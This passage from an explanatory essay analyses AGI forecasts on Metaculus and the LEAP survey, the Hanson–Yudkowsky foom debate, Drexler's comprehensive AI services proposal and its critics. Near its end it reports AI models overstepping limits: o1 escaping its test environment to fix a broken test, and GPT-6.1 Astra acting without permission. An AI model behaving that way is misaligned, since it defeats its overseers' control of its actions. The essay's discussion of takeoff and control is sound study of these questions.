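| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) |

From August 2025 to July 2026, the median for the easier question moved 16 months later, although models improved a great deal in that time. This looks like growing pessimism, but it need not be. When a date passes and nothing has happened, a forecaster has to spread the probability that was on earlier dates over the later ones. If *F*(*t*) is the original chance that the event happens by time *t*, and the event has not happened by time *T*, the new chance is

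[*F*(*t*) − *F*(*T*)] / [1 − *F*(*T*)]

In August 2025 Metaculus displayed a community forecast that gave AGI a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 9 January 2026, 50 per cent by April 2027 and 75 per cent by June 2030. Once the January date had passed without AGI, the new median would be the date at which the old forecast reached 62.5 per cent, which is roughly November 2028, halfway between the last two dates. So a forecaster who learned nothing else about AI should have moved the median 19 months later by January. The date Metaculus showed in June 2026 was about five months earlier than November 2028, so forecasters may have become slightly more optimistic.

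The group of forecasters also changes. When Metaculus showed a median of April 2030 for the harder question, 1,499 people had given forecasts. By August 2025 there were 1,741, and the median was more than two years later. Newcomers could account for some of that movement even if nobody changed their mind.

The fall between July and October 2026 is better evidence that forecasters changed their beliefs about AI. Astra came out in September, and the medians moved earlier by about a year for the easier question and two years for the harder one. A more lenient reading of the Atari rule should not have moved the harder question, which has no Atari game. Forecasters may have expected a developer's statement to close both questions, but a general change in their views about AI seems the simpler explanation.

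The October forecasts also suggest that people aren't paying close attention to the tests. Metaculus asks how long after "weak" AGI the first superintelligent AI will appear, and the median answer was 28 months. Adding that to the median date for weak AGI gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for a system that can, among other things, follow instructions to assemble a model Ferrari. Medians from separate questions do not strictly add up, and far fewer people answered the one about superintelligence. Still, a superintelligent machine could presumably assemble the model, so perhaps many forecasters respond to a question's title and not to its requirements.

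A quarter of the probability for the easier question was also on dates before 23 September 2026, a month before the copy was made. Some of those forecasts may be out of date. But the rules use the date when a developer first publicly describes the system, even if the judges rule on it much later, so forecasters can reasonably leave some probability on past dates. Those who do are predicting how the judges will rule on a system that already exists, rather than what AI will do.

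### The LEAP panel's definition

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's report on the LEAP survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026, defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each job. The comparison is with people's performance in 2025, so the standard doesn't rise as workers get better tools. Running the system may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

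This is in some ways easier to satisfy than HLMI. It leaves out physical work and a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, and it allows the machine to cost more than a person. But one system has to cover every occupation, though no rule prevents building it from specialised parts. The system also has to be on sale, so a model that could do everyone's office work would not count while its developer withheld it for safety reasons. The date therefore depends partly on company policy.

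A footnote to the same results describes the milestone as beating "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". This condition is stricter in one way, because the best person in a field is much harder to beat than someone at the 90th percentile, and looser in another, because a vast majority of tasks could leave out whole occupations. The longer definition, with its exact percentages, seems the better guide to what the panel was forecasting.

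Because nobody could test a machine against professionals in every office job, the institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree that AGI exists. The median answer was 80 per cent among both the experts and the superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). Those who supposed that this would happen then gave a year, and the medians were 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts put a quarter of the probability before 2039 and another quarter after 2065.

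The median forecast of 2050 assumes that the panel will agree before 2100, a condition the institute's heading omits. A rough combination of the experts' medians gives a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent chance of agreement by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50 per cent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 per cent, which is in about 2057 or 2058 on a straight line between the published points.

### A share of opinions is not a probability

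An earlier LEAP question described three scenarios for AI by the end of 2030, from slow to rapid progress, and asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would later choose each as the best match for actual progress. Critics objected that the institute had reported these predicted shares as the probabilities of the scenarios.

Suppose that one panellist, Ana, is certain that progress will be ambiguous and that exactly 40 per cent of the panel will choose "rapid". Another, Ben, sees a 40 per cent chance of a transformation so obvious that everyone will choose "rapid", and a 60 per cent chance of so little progress that nobody will. If *S* is the share that chooses "rapid", both expect an average share of 40 per cent:

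Ana: *E*(*S*) = 1 × 40% = 40%

Ben: *E*(*S*) = 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 0% = 40%

But Ana gives no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid", while Ben gives a 40 per cent chance. If the institute reports "a 40 per cent chance of rapid progress", that is right for Ben and wrong for Ana, but nobody can tell from their answers who holds which view. Ben might instead have answered with the most likely share, which is zero. That answer would jump to 100 per cent if he raised his chance of a transformation to 51 per cent.

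An accurate report of such a result gives the share of panellists that forecasters expect to choose the scenario. The AGI question of spring 2026 avoids the confusion because forecasters estimate the probability of a majority, and the institute reports the result as a probability. Ana would answer 0 to that question, and Ben would answer 40.

The probability that the panel agrees AGI exists can still differ from the probability that it does exist. Someone who gives AGI a 70 per cent chance of arriving by 2100, and is certain the panel would recognise it, might also think the panel would wrongly declare AGI in a third of the remaining cases. That person should answer 0.7 + 0.3 × ⅓ = 80 per cent. Someone else might give AGI an 89 per cent chance but expect the panel to recognise it only nine times in ten, and would also answer 80 per cent. The panel may also agree years after AGI arrives, or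 before it arrives if a product impresses people more than it should.

### Fixed tests and later judgement

Forecasts about fixed tests are useful because errors can show up within weeks. The same LEAP survey asked about the time horizon that METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, reports for software tasks at 80 per cent success. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, up from a starting point of 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a new model, already close to the year-end forecast. This suggests the panel may have been too cautious. The AGI forecasts may not get a similar check for decades.

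A system can pass a fixed set of tests without having the ability they are meant to measure. The tasks in the Metaculus questions are all fairly short, so a system might do every one and still be unable to manage a month-long project. Defenders of the questions reply that one unified system with such different skills would be able to do many other things too. That depends on how much skills transfer, so a forecaster who thinks AI progresses through separate tools should give the reply much less weight. The reply is also weaker if a developer trains for the listed tests, which the clause against separate sub-systems allows. Traders in a tiny Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, put a 76 per cent chance on the
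system that settles the harder question not deserving the name AGI.

The opposite error is also possible. A system could do most office work, and so satisfy LEAP's definition, but fail both of Metaculus's because nobody had connected it to a robot or tried it on an old video game.

A panel can ignore such accidents and consider the whole range of work. Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Toby Walsh, who suspects there will never be a single test for AGI because of the word "general". But a panel's standards can shift, even when its members have the definition in front of them. People also read the same description differently. Some readers of the LEAP scenarios thought AI had already reached the slow-progress scenario for 2030, which baffled others. Panellists in 2040 may take for granted abilities that would have amazed them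 in 2026, or accept a weaker system because everyone around them already calls it AGI.

A forecaster who distrusts both methods could ask the panel to judge machines on a fixed set of work, such as a random sample of real assignments from many occupations, and compare their results with those of professionals from 2025. The panel would still have to assess quality, but regrading the 2025 work would reveal any change in its standards. This would cost far more than a vote or a benchmark, but it would also show what share of the assignments machines can do each year, which is more informative than a single arrival date.

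## Hanson and Yudkowsky on many small tools or one general learner

People who answer surveys and forecasting questions rarely have to say why they expect AI to improve quickly or slowly. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky spent several weeks arguing about those reasons on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints the posts along with some later ones. "Foom" is their word for a single AI quickly becoming far more capable than anything else in the world, perhaps within weeks or even hours.

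Both men thought machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, but Hanson expected software copies of human brains to come first and Yudkowsky expected programs designed from scratch. Kaj Sotala, who summarised the debate for the book, reports that Hanson gave less than a 1 per cent chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky gave it more than 10 per cent.

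The debate covers two questions that are easy to confuse, how quickly AI as a whole improves and how far one project can get ahead of the others. Hanson thought an economy of machine workers might double in size every week to month, compared with about every sixteen years today, but he doubted that one project could grow like that while everyone else fell behind. Yudkowsky remarked that most of his critics objected to the word "fast", whereas Hanson objected to "local".

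### Hanson's case for many small tools

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are good at improving one another. It keeps its inventions secret, uses each generation of tools to build a better one, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this could work, then described Douglas Engelbart, who had come close to trying it. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and by 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. In the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Hanson doubts that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had seen modern software, because good tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them.

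In a later post, Hanson made the same point about cities. The land around New York is worth trillions of dollars because of the way people there interact, so anyone with a deep theory of cities could make a fortune by designing a better one. Nobody expects this to happen, because a city works well when many details are right. Hanson thinks the same is true of minds.

Hanson calls a system's many small, separable parts its "content" and the few features that everything else depends on its "architecture". He admired Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, for its focus on content. Lenat had concluded that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no real knowledge, only words with no meaning attached.

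AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from 2019, adds some detail to the 2008 posts. Together they give this argument:

1. To be capable across a whole economy, an AI needs many tools that are not fully general, and most of the value lies in the more specific ones.
2. Most progress comes from small innovations, with a larger one now and then.
3. Innovations spread between firms through trade, copying and leaks.
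4. Therefore no single project gets far ahead of all the others.

Hanson argues that innovations are mostly small, and he points to the best locomotive available at each date since about 1800. Its performance sometimes jumped, but the biggest jumps were a small part of the total gain. He also notes that in every academic field, the most-cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations. Neither comparison is very close, because citations measure attention and a locomotive does only one job. The history of locomotives therefore can't show what happens when an innovation improves many abilities at once.

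Hanson bases his claim about speed on the premise that AI will advance through many small innovations, but this only implies that progress will be smooth. A thousand small steps could take a year or a century. Hanson accepts this, and wrote that an AI industry built on shared content might grow very quickly as a whole. When he told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, he was also assuming that research would continue at roughly its past pace. He distrusts the shorter dates that AI researchers give in surveys, partly because they give much later dates when asked about job losses.

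Hanson's claim that nobody gets far ahead depends on his premise that firms share their advances. Otherwise, a firm could keep hundreds of small advances to itself and gradually pull ahead. Hanson doesn't think sharing is guaranteed, and he lists legal barriers and the advantages of past success among the factors that could widen a lead. But he thinks information leaks more easily than it used to, so the gains from farming and industry spread more evenly than the gains from the first human brains.

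### Yudkowsky's case for a general learner

Yudkowsky's best-known evidence is a comparison between chimpanzees and humans. By his figures, chimpanzees share 95 per cent of human DNA and have brains a quarter of the size, and their lineage separated from ours only a few million years ago. Yet four chimpanzees can't do the work of one person, and nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France. Human brains did not evolve separate parts for physics, chemistry and computer programming. A fairly small biological change seems to have made people better at learning in general, which allowed them to develop all these skills.

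Hanson replied that this may have been a one-time gain, made when brains became good enough to pass on culture, with later progress coming from accumulated knowledge. Yudkowsky himself notes that people today have the same brain structures as the first farmers, which suggests that most progress since then has come from accumulated knowledge. But he adds that this knowledge is useless to a chimpanzee. Both points seem right, perhaps because a brain has to pass some threshold before knowledge can build up. In that case, the human example shows that one very large gain was possible, but not that more would follow.

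Hanson also argued that chimpanzees fell behind because useful genes could not cross from one species to another, whereas software can be copied. Yudkowsky answered that people could not install an AI's improved mental machinery in their own heads. That explains why humans might fall behind AI, but not why other AI projects would, and Hanson kept asking for an argument on this point.

The chimpanzee argument doesn't by itself imply a fast takeoff, since the change took millions of years. For speed, Yudkowsky relies on self-improvement. Natural selection produces better cats, but the cats do not improve natural selection. Scientists make discoveries, but these have left the human brain much as it was. An AI that could redesign itself would be improving the very thing that makes the improvements. His full argument is roughly this:

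1. Small changes to the design of a general learner can bring large gains in many fields at once, as they did for humans.
2. A capable enough AI can make such changes to its own design.
3. Each improvement helps the AI find further improvements, by enough to keep the process going.
4. Each round of improvement is short, because computers are much faster than neurons.
5. Therefore one AI can become overwhelmingly capable before anyone else catches up.

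The claim about speed rests on improvements that sustain themselves and on short rounds. Yudkowsky compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron leads to 0.9994 more and grows if it leads to 1.0006. Suppose that each improvement to an AI leads to *k* further improvements in the next round. If *k* is less than 1, the total number that follow from a single improvement, counting the first, is

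1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *k*)

With *k* = 0.9994 this comes to about 1,667, after which progress stops unless people contribute something new. With *k* = 1.0006 progress never stops, but it can still be slow, because the number of improvements per round doubles only about every 1,156 rounds (ln 2 / ln 1.0006). That doubling takes about 19 hours if a round lasts a minute, or 96 years if each new version takes a month to train and test.

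Yudkowsky expects short rounds because a 2-gigahertz processor can perform about 10¹⁵ operations one after another in a week. He also says his argument would still hold if the whole rise took two years. But if an AI has to wait for new chips, physical experiments or long training runs, its thinking speed doesn't determine how long a round takes.

There was little evidence about the value of *k*. Yudkowsky argued that human evolution did not need exponentially more time for each increase in ability, and that human thinking has many obvious flaws to correct. Hanson answered that he could see a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. In his view, dozens of factors usually speed one another up in a growing economy and nearly always produce ordinary exponential growth. He counted only three large, lasting jumps in the growth rate, which came with the first humans,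 farming and industry.

They also disagreed about how much growth a foom would need. Hanson guessed more than 20 orders of magnitude, or sixty doublings (strictly about 66). He pointed out that even twenty deep insights, each doubling an AI's ability, would multiply it only about a million times. Yudkowsky thought an AI that had reached the critical point would need to improve by only two to six orders of magnitude before it could develop advanced nanotechnology, which would help it with the rest of the growth.

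### How far one advance can take one team

An example shows why the size of innovations matters. Suppose human-level ability is worth 1,000 points. In an even world, 1,000 advances add one point each. In a lumpy world, one advance adds 500 points and 500 others add one point each. In both worlds, every firm already has the same 400 small advances. One firm then makes the most valuable advance still available and keeps it secret.

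| | Even world | Lumpy world |
|---|---|---|
| Every firm's score before | 400 | 400 |
| Leader's score after | 401 | 900 |
| Leader's advantage | 0.25% | 125% |
| Highest score a rival can reach without that advance | 999 | 500 |

A firm would need 40 secret advances to get 10 per cent ahead in the even world, but one is enough to more than double its score in the lumpy world. Rivals in the lumpy world who find everything else still have only 500 points.

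If rivals can copy the big advance after six months, however, the leader has only six months to turn its lead into a foom by using its extra ability to make further advances. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on self-improvement as well as large innovations, unless a firm can keep its discoveries secret for a long time.

The size of innovations also affects how certain a forecast can be. Hanson gives the example of an AI expected in 200 years that depends on a single breakthrough. If the breakthrough is equally likely at any time, it has about a 0.5 per cent chance of happening next year. Suppose instead that the AI needs 1,000 separate advances, which arrive at random at an average of five a year. The expected wait is still 200 years, but the standard deviation is only √1000 / 5, or about six years, and the AI has practically no chance of arriving within a century. That confidence depends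 on the pace staying the same. If AI tools helped researchers make fifty advances a year, the expected wait would fall to 20 years, even though every advance was small.

The points in the example also do not show how many fields an advance affects. Hanson compares human-level AI to a nation's economy, which grows more steadily than a single firm because it combines so many activities. An advance that doubles output in one of 100 equally valuable fields raises total output by 1 per cent, while one that doubles output in all of them doubles the total. How far an AI project can leap therefore depends on both the size of the gain in any one field and how much of it transfers to others.

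### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 Google DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without using human games, and reached a superhuman level in three days. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argues that this favours his side. The new program had a simpler design than its predecessor, with one neural network instead of two. Doing without centuries of human knowledge about Go made it play better, whereas Hanson had expected accumulated knowledge to matter more than architecture. DeepMind also seemed to be well ahead of everyone else. The speed of progress surprised even Yudkowsky, who lost money betting against it. Within about two years, Go programs went from posing no threat to professionals to being far better than them, without any AI redesigning itself.

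Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more of computer science's many simple, general tools, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, which also outperform people at specific tasks in many fields. He argued that finding another did not show that a few such tools would be enough for everything. Two years later, he agreed in a conversation with AI Impacts that AlphaGo was a lump, but said it was in line with the lumps of the previous seventy years of computing. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, also thinks that Yudkowsky overestimates the jump. In a published discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he asks whether the use of neural networks would even be noticeable on a graph of chess programs' progress over time.

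AlphaGo Zero shows that a general learning method can replace a great deal of human expertise. But Go, unlike nursing or accountancy, has exact rules and a clear winner, and a computer can easily practise it millions of times. Yudkowsky acknowledges that Go is a closed system, but answers that people still took centuries to learn it. That supports his view of how quickly machines can learn once they have the information they need. It is much weaker evidence about whether learning transfers to other fields, since the trained program could play only Go. By the measure in the last example, DeepMind had made an enormous gain in one small field.

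### Language models

Language models are better evidence about transfer, and they count against Hanson's expectation that most ability would come from specific tools. One model can translate, write programs and answer medical questions. Hanson had also expected serious AI projects to want Cyc's hand-entered knowledge, but developers gave their models much broader knowledge by training them on ordinary text. Yudkowsky has since said that deep learning, the method behind these models, generalised faster and earlier than he had argued in 2008.

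Yet Yudkowsky had expected progress to come by a different route. In 2008 he thought architecture was mostly a matter of deep insights into how intelligence works. He mocked the idea of estimating how many operations the brain performs each second, raising money for a computer that could match it, and running the best available neural network on that computer. He accepted that copying the brain or simulating evolution would eventually work, but did not say the same of the neural network plan, which is fairly close to what AI companies went on to do.

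Language models also depend heavily on accumulated human knowledge, which, unlike AlphaGo Zero, they learn from an enormous quantity of human writing. So Hanson seems to have been right that content matters a great deal, but wrong about how AI would acquire it. One general method could absorb it from text, so engineers did not have to assemble it piece by piece.

Hanson has done better on whether one project would pull far ahead of the others. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stayed fairly close together, and when one releases a clearly better model, the others have usually produced something comparable within months. They use similar methods, draw on much of the same published research and hire one another's staff. Hanson thought that leaks and shared standards of this kind would limit a lead.

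Yudkowsky expected the decisive jump only after an AI could sustain its own improvement, but he argues that earlier evidence, including DeepMind's lead in Go, can begin to settle the debate. By the same standard, the lack of a lasting lead in language models is evidence against him. That evidence is not decisive, because neither case tests whether an AI's improvements to itself would be enough to sustain further improvement.

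Hanson has changed his position very little. After chatbots became popular, he wrote that they were especially unlike the systems that worried Yudkowsky, which would improve themselves, act on their own plans and hide their intentions. His claim was fair for early chatbots, but it fits less well for recent agents such as GPT-6.1 Astra, which sometimes acted without permission.

Hanson debated the subject again in 2024, this time with Liron Shapira, who largely shares Yudkowsky's view. In *Robin Hanson & Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, Shapira (2024) puts his own probability of an AI catastrophe at about 50 per cent and Hanson's at less than 1 per cent. Hanson gave a similar figure in 2008, but it was for the sudden rise of a single AI, which is only one way an AI catastrophe could happen.

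Hanson told AI Impacts that he might change his mind if he saw examples of large innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, and especially if he saw evidence of important differences in architecture between human brains and those of other primates. He thinks the research so far points to several modest changes. He has also asked for a data set of software projects that would show whether innovations in AI are larger and more general than those in other software.

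In 2008 Yudkowsky argued both that AI would be general and that it would arrive suddenly and in one place. With language models, one method brought gains in many fields, but those gains came over many generations of models and at several companies, with no single step that left everyone else far behind. This is evidence that a broad learner can also develop gradually, through many improvements that competing firms share.

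## Drexler's proposal that general AI could be a collection of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler proposes that general AI could take the form of a large, growing collection of services, each built for a bounded kind of task. He calls this comprehensive AI services (CAIS). Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, wrote the report at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Yudkowsky's 2008 case for very rapid progress rested on a single AI that redesigns itself, but Drexler argues that progress could be just as rapid without one. A forecaster who accepts the proposal needs separate dates for when machines can collectively do everything and when a single machine can, and the second might never come.

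### How a collection becomes general

Drexler starts from how companies make AI systems. Researchers develop methods, engineers use them to train a system for some purpose, and the released version then stays the same until its makers replace it. The released system does not need the ability to produce a better version. People learn while they work, which makes this easy to overlook, but Drexler points out that we would still call a brilliant scientist intelligent if an injury stopped her forming new long-term memories. An AI system can similarly be designed to work without learning, with all the learning done elsewhere. If *N* self-driving cars send their data to one training centre, the centre gathers experience *N* times as fast as it would from a single car, and the cost of learning from that data is only about 1/*N* as much per car.

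Drexler uses "service" to mean a task performed for a client, who may be a person or another program. His main example is translation. A superhuman translator might need more knowledge of history, chemistry and engineering than any person has, because it has to translate texts about all of them. But each task ends when it has produced the translation. Developers who optimise it for quality and speed would remove any computation spent on other things, so Drexler sees no reason why great knowledge should turn it into an agent with its own plans. This argument is convincing for translation but less so for a task like running a company, which has no obvious end.

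Existing services can also develop new ones. Suppose a hospital wants software to read a new kind of scan. One service asks the doctors what they need to find and which mistakes would be dangerous. Another proposes a design that reuses existing image-recognition parts, a third trains it, and a rival service looks for cases where it fails. After release, another service collects the doctors' complaints for the next version. None of these services, including the finished scan reader, can both read scans and design software. But together they can produce new tools, and the hospital could later ask for one to help with its accounts.

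Drexler treats general intelligence as the ability to develop new abilities, and he attributes it to the whole collection of services. He says that "comprehensive" in his phrase "comprehensive AI services" means much the same as "general" in AGI. The collection could include a service that takes requests in ordinary language and passes them to the others, so that it would seem to users like one helpful general AI.

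Such a collection would meet some human-level milestones much more easily than others. Full automation of labour requires only that machines could be built for any occupation, so a collection that can develop any service on request might qualify before most of the services exist. Metaculus excludes a system cobbled together from specialised sub-systems, so even if the same collection did all the world's work, it might never qualify there, depending on how the judges interpret that rule.

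### Rapid progress without a self-improving agent

Drexler's argument for acceleration is short:

1. Advances in AI will let people automate and speed up every human task, a little at a time.
2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
3. Therefore advances in AI will automate and speed up AI research, a little at a time.

When Drexler wrote, researchers were already using automated searches to find better network designs and training rules, although people still had to define the options to search. He expected the researchers' role to shift gradually from technical work to describing what they wanted and judging the results.

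AI progress could accelerate as machines do more of the research. Suppose people do a share *h* of the work behind each advance, and machines do the rest in almost no time. An hour of human research then produces 1/*h* times as much progress as it would without machines. That is twice as much when machines do half the work, ten times as much when they do 90 per cent and a hundred times as much when they do 99 per cent. Better AI reduces *h*, which brings the next improvement sooner. No system has to rewrite its own code for this to happen, because the field of AI improves as a whole.

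Drexler's argument includes no dates. He says it requires no assumption about the pace or order in which people automate the tasks, but a forecaster needs such an assumption. The last few tasks might take decades, or experiments might take so long that fast thinking hardly helps. His first premise also assumes that AI will eventually be able to do all human work, which sceptics about AGI doubt.

Drexler's argument weakens the common association of specialised tools with slow change. Hanson had used the spread of small tools to argue that no single project would race ahead, though he accepted that the whole industry might grow quickly. Drexler makes speed a central point. He worries that people who think an intelligence explosion requires a self-improving agent have become complacent, and he thinks familiar harms such as criminal use and economic disruption could come sooner than they expect.

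### Why services might come before a general agent

An agent that improves itself must be good at AI research. Drexler reasons that its developers would first have weaker systems with some of the same skill, and would use them to speed up their ordinary work. By the time anyone could build the self-improving agent, developers would already have used these skills to build a wide range of advanced services. The agent would also be harder to build than the services, since its makers would have to combine research ability, general competence and independent action in one system.

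Drexler also argues that a self-modifying agent would add nothing except risk if a collection of services could develop whatever a customer asks for. Customers want particular jobs done, such as driving a car, caring for a patient or proving a theorem, and no single job needs every skill. Separate services also allow useful checks, because engineers can use one to criticise another's proposals and can test each on its own.

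The claim about order seems stronger than the claim about value. It depends only on weaker research systems coming before stronger ones, while the claim about value depends on people being able to divide what they want into tasks. Someone who wants an AI to "make this business succeed" may not know what the tasks are.

Drexler thought people would probably build dangerous agents "unless actively prevented", since many people want to and advanced services would make it easier. He saw no sharp line between a safe service and an unsafe agent, and he warned that services working together might begin to behave like an agent that nobody had designed. He hoped that powerful services would exist by the time dangerous agents were built and would help people control them. His forecast that services would be built instead of agents is therefore the more optimistic one, and it depends partly on what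 people choose to build. He argued most firmly that services would come before agents.

### Would agents outcompete tools?

The best-known case against relying on AI tools is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI. The essay mainly argues against AI that only gives information, as Google Maps suggests a route and leaves the driving to a person. Some people had proposed building advanced AI this way because a person would have to approve every action.

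Branwen objects on economic grounds that the person becomes a bottleneck. If people account for a share *h* of the time a process takes, making everything else instantaneous can speed it up by a factor of 1/*h* at most. A trading program that spends half its time waiting for a human decision can become at most twice as fast. People may also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play together, the human partners at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

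Branwen also argues that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. An early version of AlphaGo learned to predict human moves, but it became superhuman only after playing against itself and exploring positions that people had never reached. Similarly, a robot learning passively to grip a cup from a recording of random arm movements would have little to copy, because almost none of the movements would succeed. An agent could try something, get a little closer and try again. Branwen adds what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to do nothing but answer questions.

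These are good arguments against tools that only advise, but they are weaker against Drexler's services, many of which act. He counts steering a car as a service, and he expected developers to build stable agents for particular tasks. Branwen also uses "action" broadly enough to include a neural network's choice of which words in a sentence to concentrate on, and by that standard a translation program is already an agent. The competition argument also doesn't show that one agent should do every job. A trading agent with no human supervisor may beat one that has to wait for approval, but being able to nurse a patient wouldn't help it trade.

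A harder objection to answer is that people will be under pressure to let AI act alone on long, open-ended assignments. Drexler accepts that people will hand over quick tactical decisions in markets and war, but he expects them to keep strategic decisions, where the stakes are higher and there is time to consider advice. Branwen would presumably answer that people stop checking advice once it is usually right.

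Developers have so far moved in the direction Branwen predicted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies are trying to build agents because their users want them. It also claims that training a model to be more effective tends to make it more driven, citing OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to repair a broken test. One incident is weak evidence for a general tendency, though similar behaviour led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra.

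Some people who expect agents to be useful still think that tools will supply most of the intelligence. They think the hard part is training a very large model to predict static data, and that turning the model into an agent adds fairly little. The usual reply is that the data was written by people, who are agents, so a model that predicts their writing also learns to imitate their plans. Both points can be right. If a model trained only to predict text already contains a good deal of planning, that would explain why developers could turn it into an agent so easily.

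### Does the work divide into bounded tasks?

AI safety researchers also responded to Drexler's report in detail. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo calls the ideas important but doubts many of the conclusions. Rohin Shah's summary of *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) is more sympathetic, and he defended much of the proposal in a long exchange with Ngo.

Ngo and Shah disagreed first about what to compare AI with. Ngo noted that the only general intelligence we know of is a species of individuals who pursue open-ended goals. Shah preferred to compare AI with earlier technologies, whose history favours gradual improvement of many parts. Ngo replied that no earlier technology had looked like a collection of services able to do all human work either. Neither comparison settles much, as Shah more or less admitted when he said they were arguing over which set of examples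 to use.

Ngo's more specific objection is that even if each service is bounded, something has to decide which ones to use on an unfamiliar problem, and that seems to require a broad understanding of the world. An overseer with that understanding and a goal might be the general agent that Drexler hoped to avoid. Shah answered that a bounded service can have broad understanding, as the translator does, and that the overseer might itself consist of bounded services. Ngo and Shah agreed that the crucial question was how well complex work divides into parts.

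Shah and Ngo tested the question on the job of a chief executive. Shah expected people to stay involved in nearly all important decisions for a long time, much as he follows Google Maps but checks that it isn't sending him down a closed road. The AI adviser would do most of the thinking, so their checks would not slow a company down much. Ngo thought this conceded the point, because a person who only approves the adviser's decisions is like a board of directors, and the AI is in effect the chief executive. Running a company also involves unpredictable events and a goal with no natural end, so it is one of the least promising jobs to treat as a bounded service.

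Ngo expected "the first half" of Drexler's forecast to come true, with services spreading through industry. But he thought they would never become comprehensive, and that research on general agents would continue and eventually overtake them. Shah had a little hope that services could be used to control later agents. He put the chance that services would be powerful enough and global coordination good enough at perhaps 5 per cent, a number he said he had made up.

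Ngo also thought researchers were biased towards agents with goals, and saw this bias in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial, error and reward. He said he would withdraw the objection if most researchers gave equally serious thought to the prospect of AGI from supervised learning, which relies on examples that people provide. Shah replied that there were good reasons not to expect AGI from supervised learning, mainly that such systems would be limited to human performance. A month after Drexler's report appeared, OpenAI published GPT-2, a language model that had learned by predicting human text.

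### Foundation models

Critics also objected that a sufficiently general learning algorithm would make separate services pointless, since one algorithm could learn both to translate and to read scans. Drexler replies that being able to learn any skill is different from having learned it. Time, data and computing power are limited, so no system will acquire every skill. Engineers can also use one general algorithm to produce many specialised products.

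That reply is correct about algorithms, but it does not cover the possibility that the product itself would be general. A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains once on very broad data and then adapts to many tasks at a small fraction of the original cost. In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023), the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that Drexler's report missed this. Barnett took the report to mean, perhaps not as Drexler intended, that companies would train a new model from scratch for each task, starting with the cheapest, and that automation would therefore spread slowly through the economy.

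Barnett uses invented figures to show the difference. If automating each task from scratch costs $1 trillion, automating *n* tasks with separate systems costs $1,000*n* billion. If a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion, the total is $(999 + *n*) billion.

| Tasks automated | Separate systems | One general model, then adapted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
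| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion |

Automating the first task costs the same either way. After that, the owner of the general model can automate another 99 tasks for less than a tenth of the cost of the first. The economy would quickly go from almost no automation to a great deal, and the dates in the ten-task example would fall close together. Barnett calls this a single big "lump" of innovation, the opposite of what Hanson predicted.

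But this result depends on adaptation being cheap. If the general model cost $500 billion and each adaptation another $500 billion, automating a hundred tasks would cost $50.5 trillion, and automation would again spread slowly. Adaptation may well be cheap for drafting contracts and expensive for plumbing, which needs a capable robot and data about old houses. Foundation models are therefore better evidence that office work will be automated at around the same time than that all work will be.

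Barnett also accepts that generality comes by degrees, since each GPT model was more general than the last. He guessed that developers would need between 5 and 10 orders of magnitude more training compute to get from a model that can automate a few valuable tasks to one that can automate almost everything. If training compute grew fourfold every year, 5 orders of magnitude would take about 8 years and 10 would take about 17. At the lower end, Barnett would expect a fast takeoff, though not one much like Yudkowsky's foom.

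Like Tomašev and colleagues, he expects specialised services to stay in business because they cost less, although a company that wants an AI chief executive might pay for as much generality as it can get. But the services in Drexler's collection would be built on a handful of models, since few firms can afford to train one, and any fault in a model could reappear in all the products based on it.

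### Drexler's own reassessment

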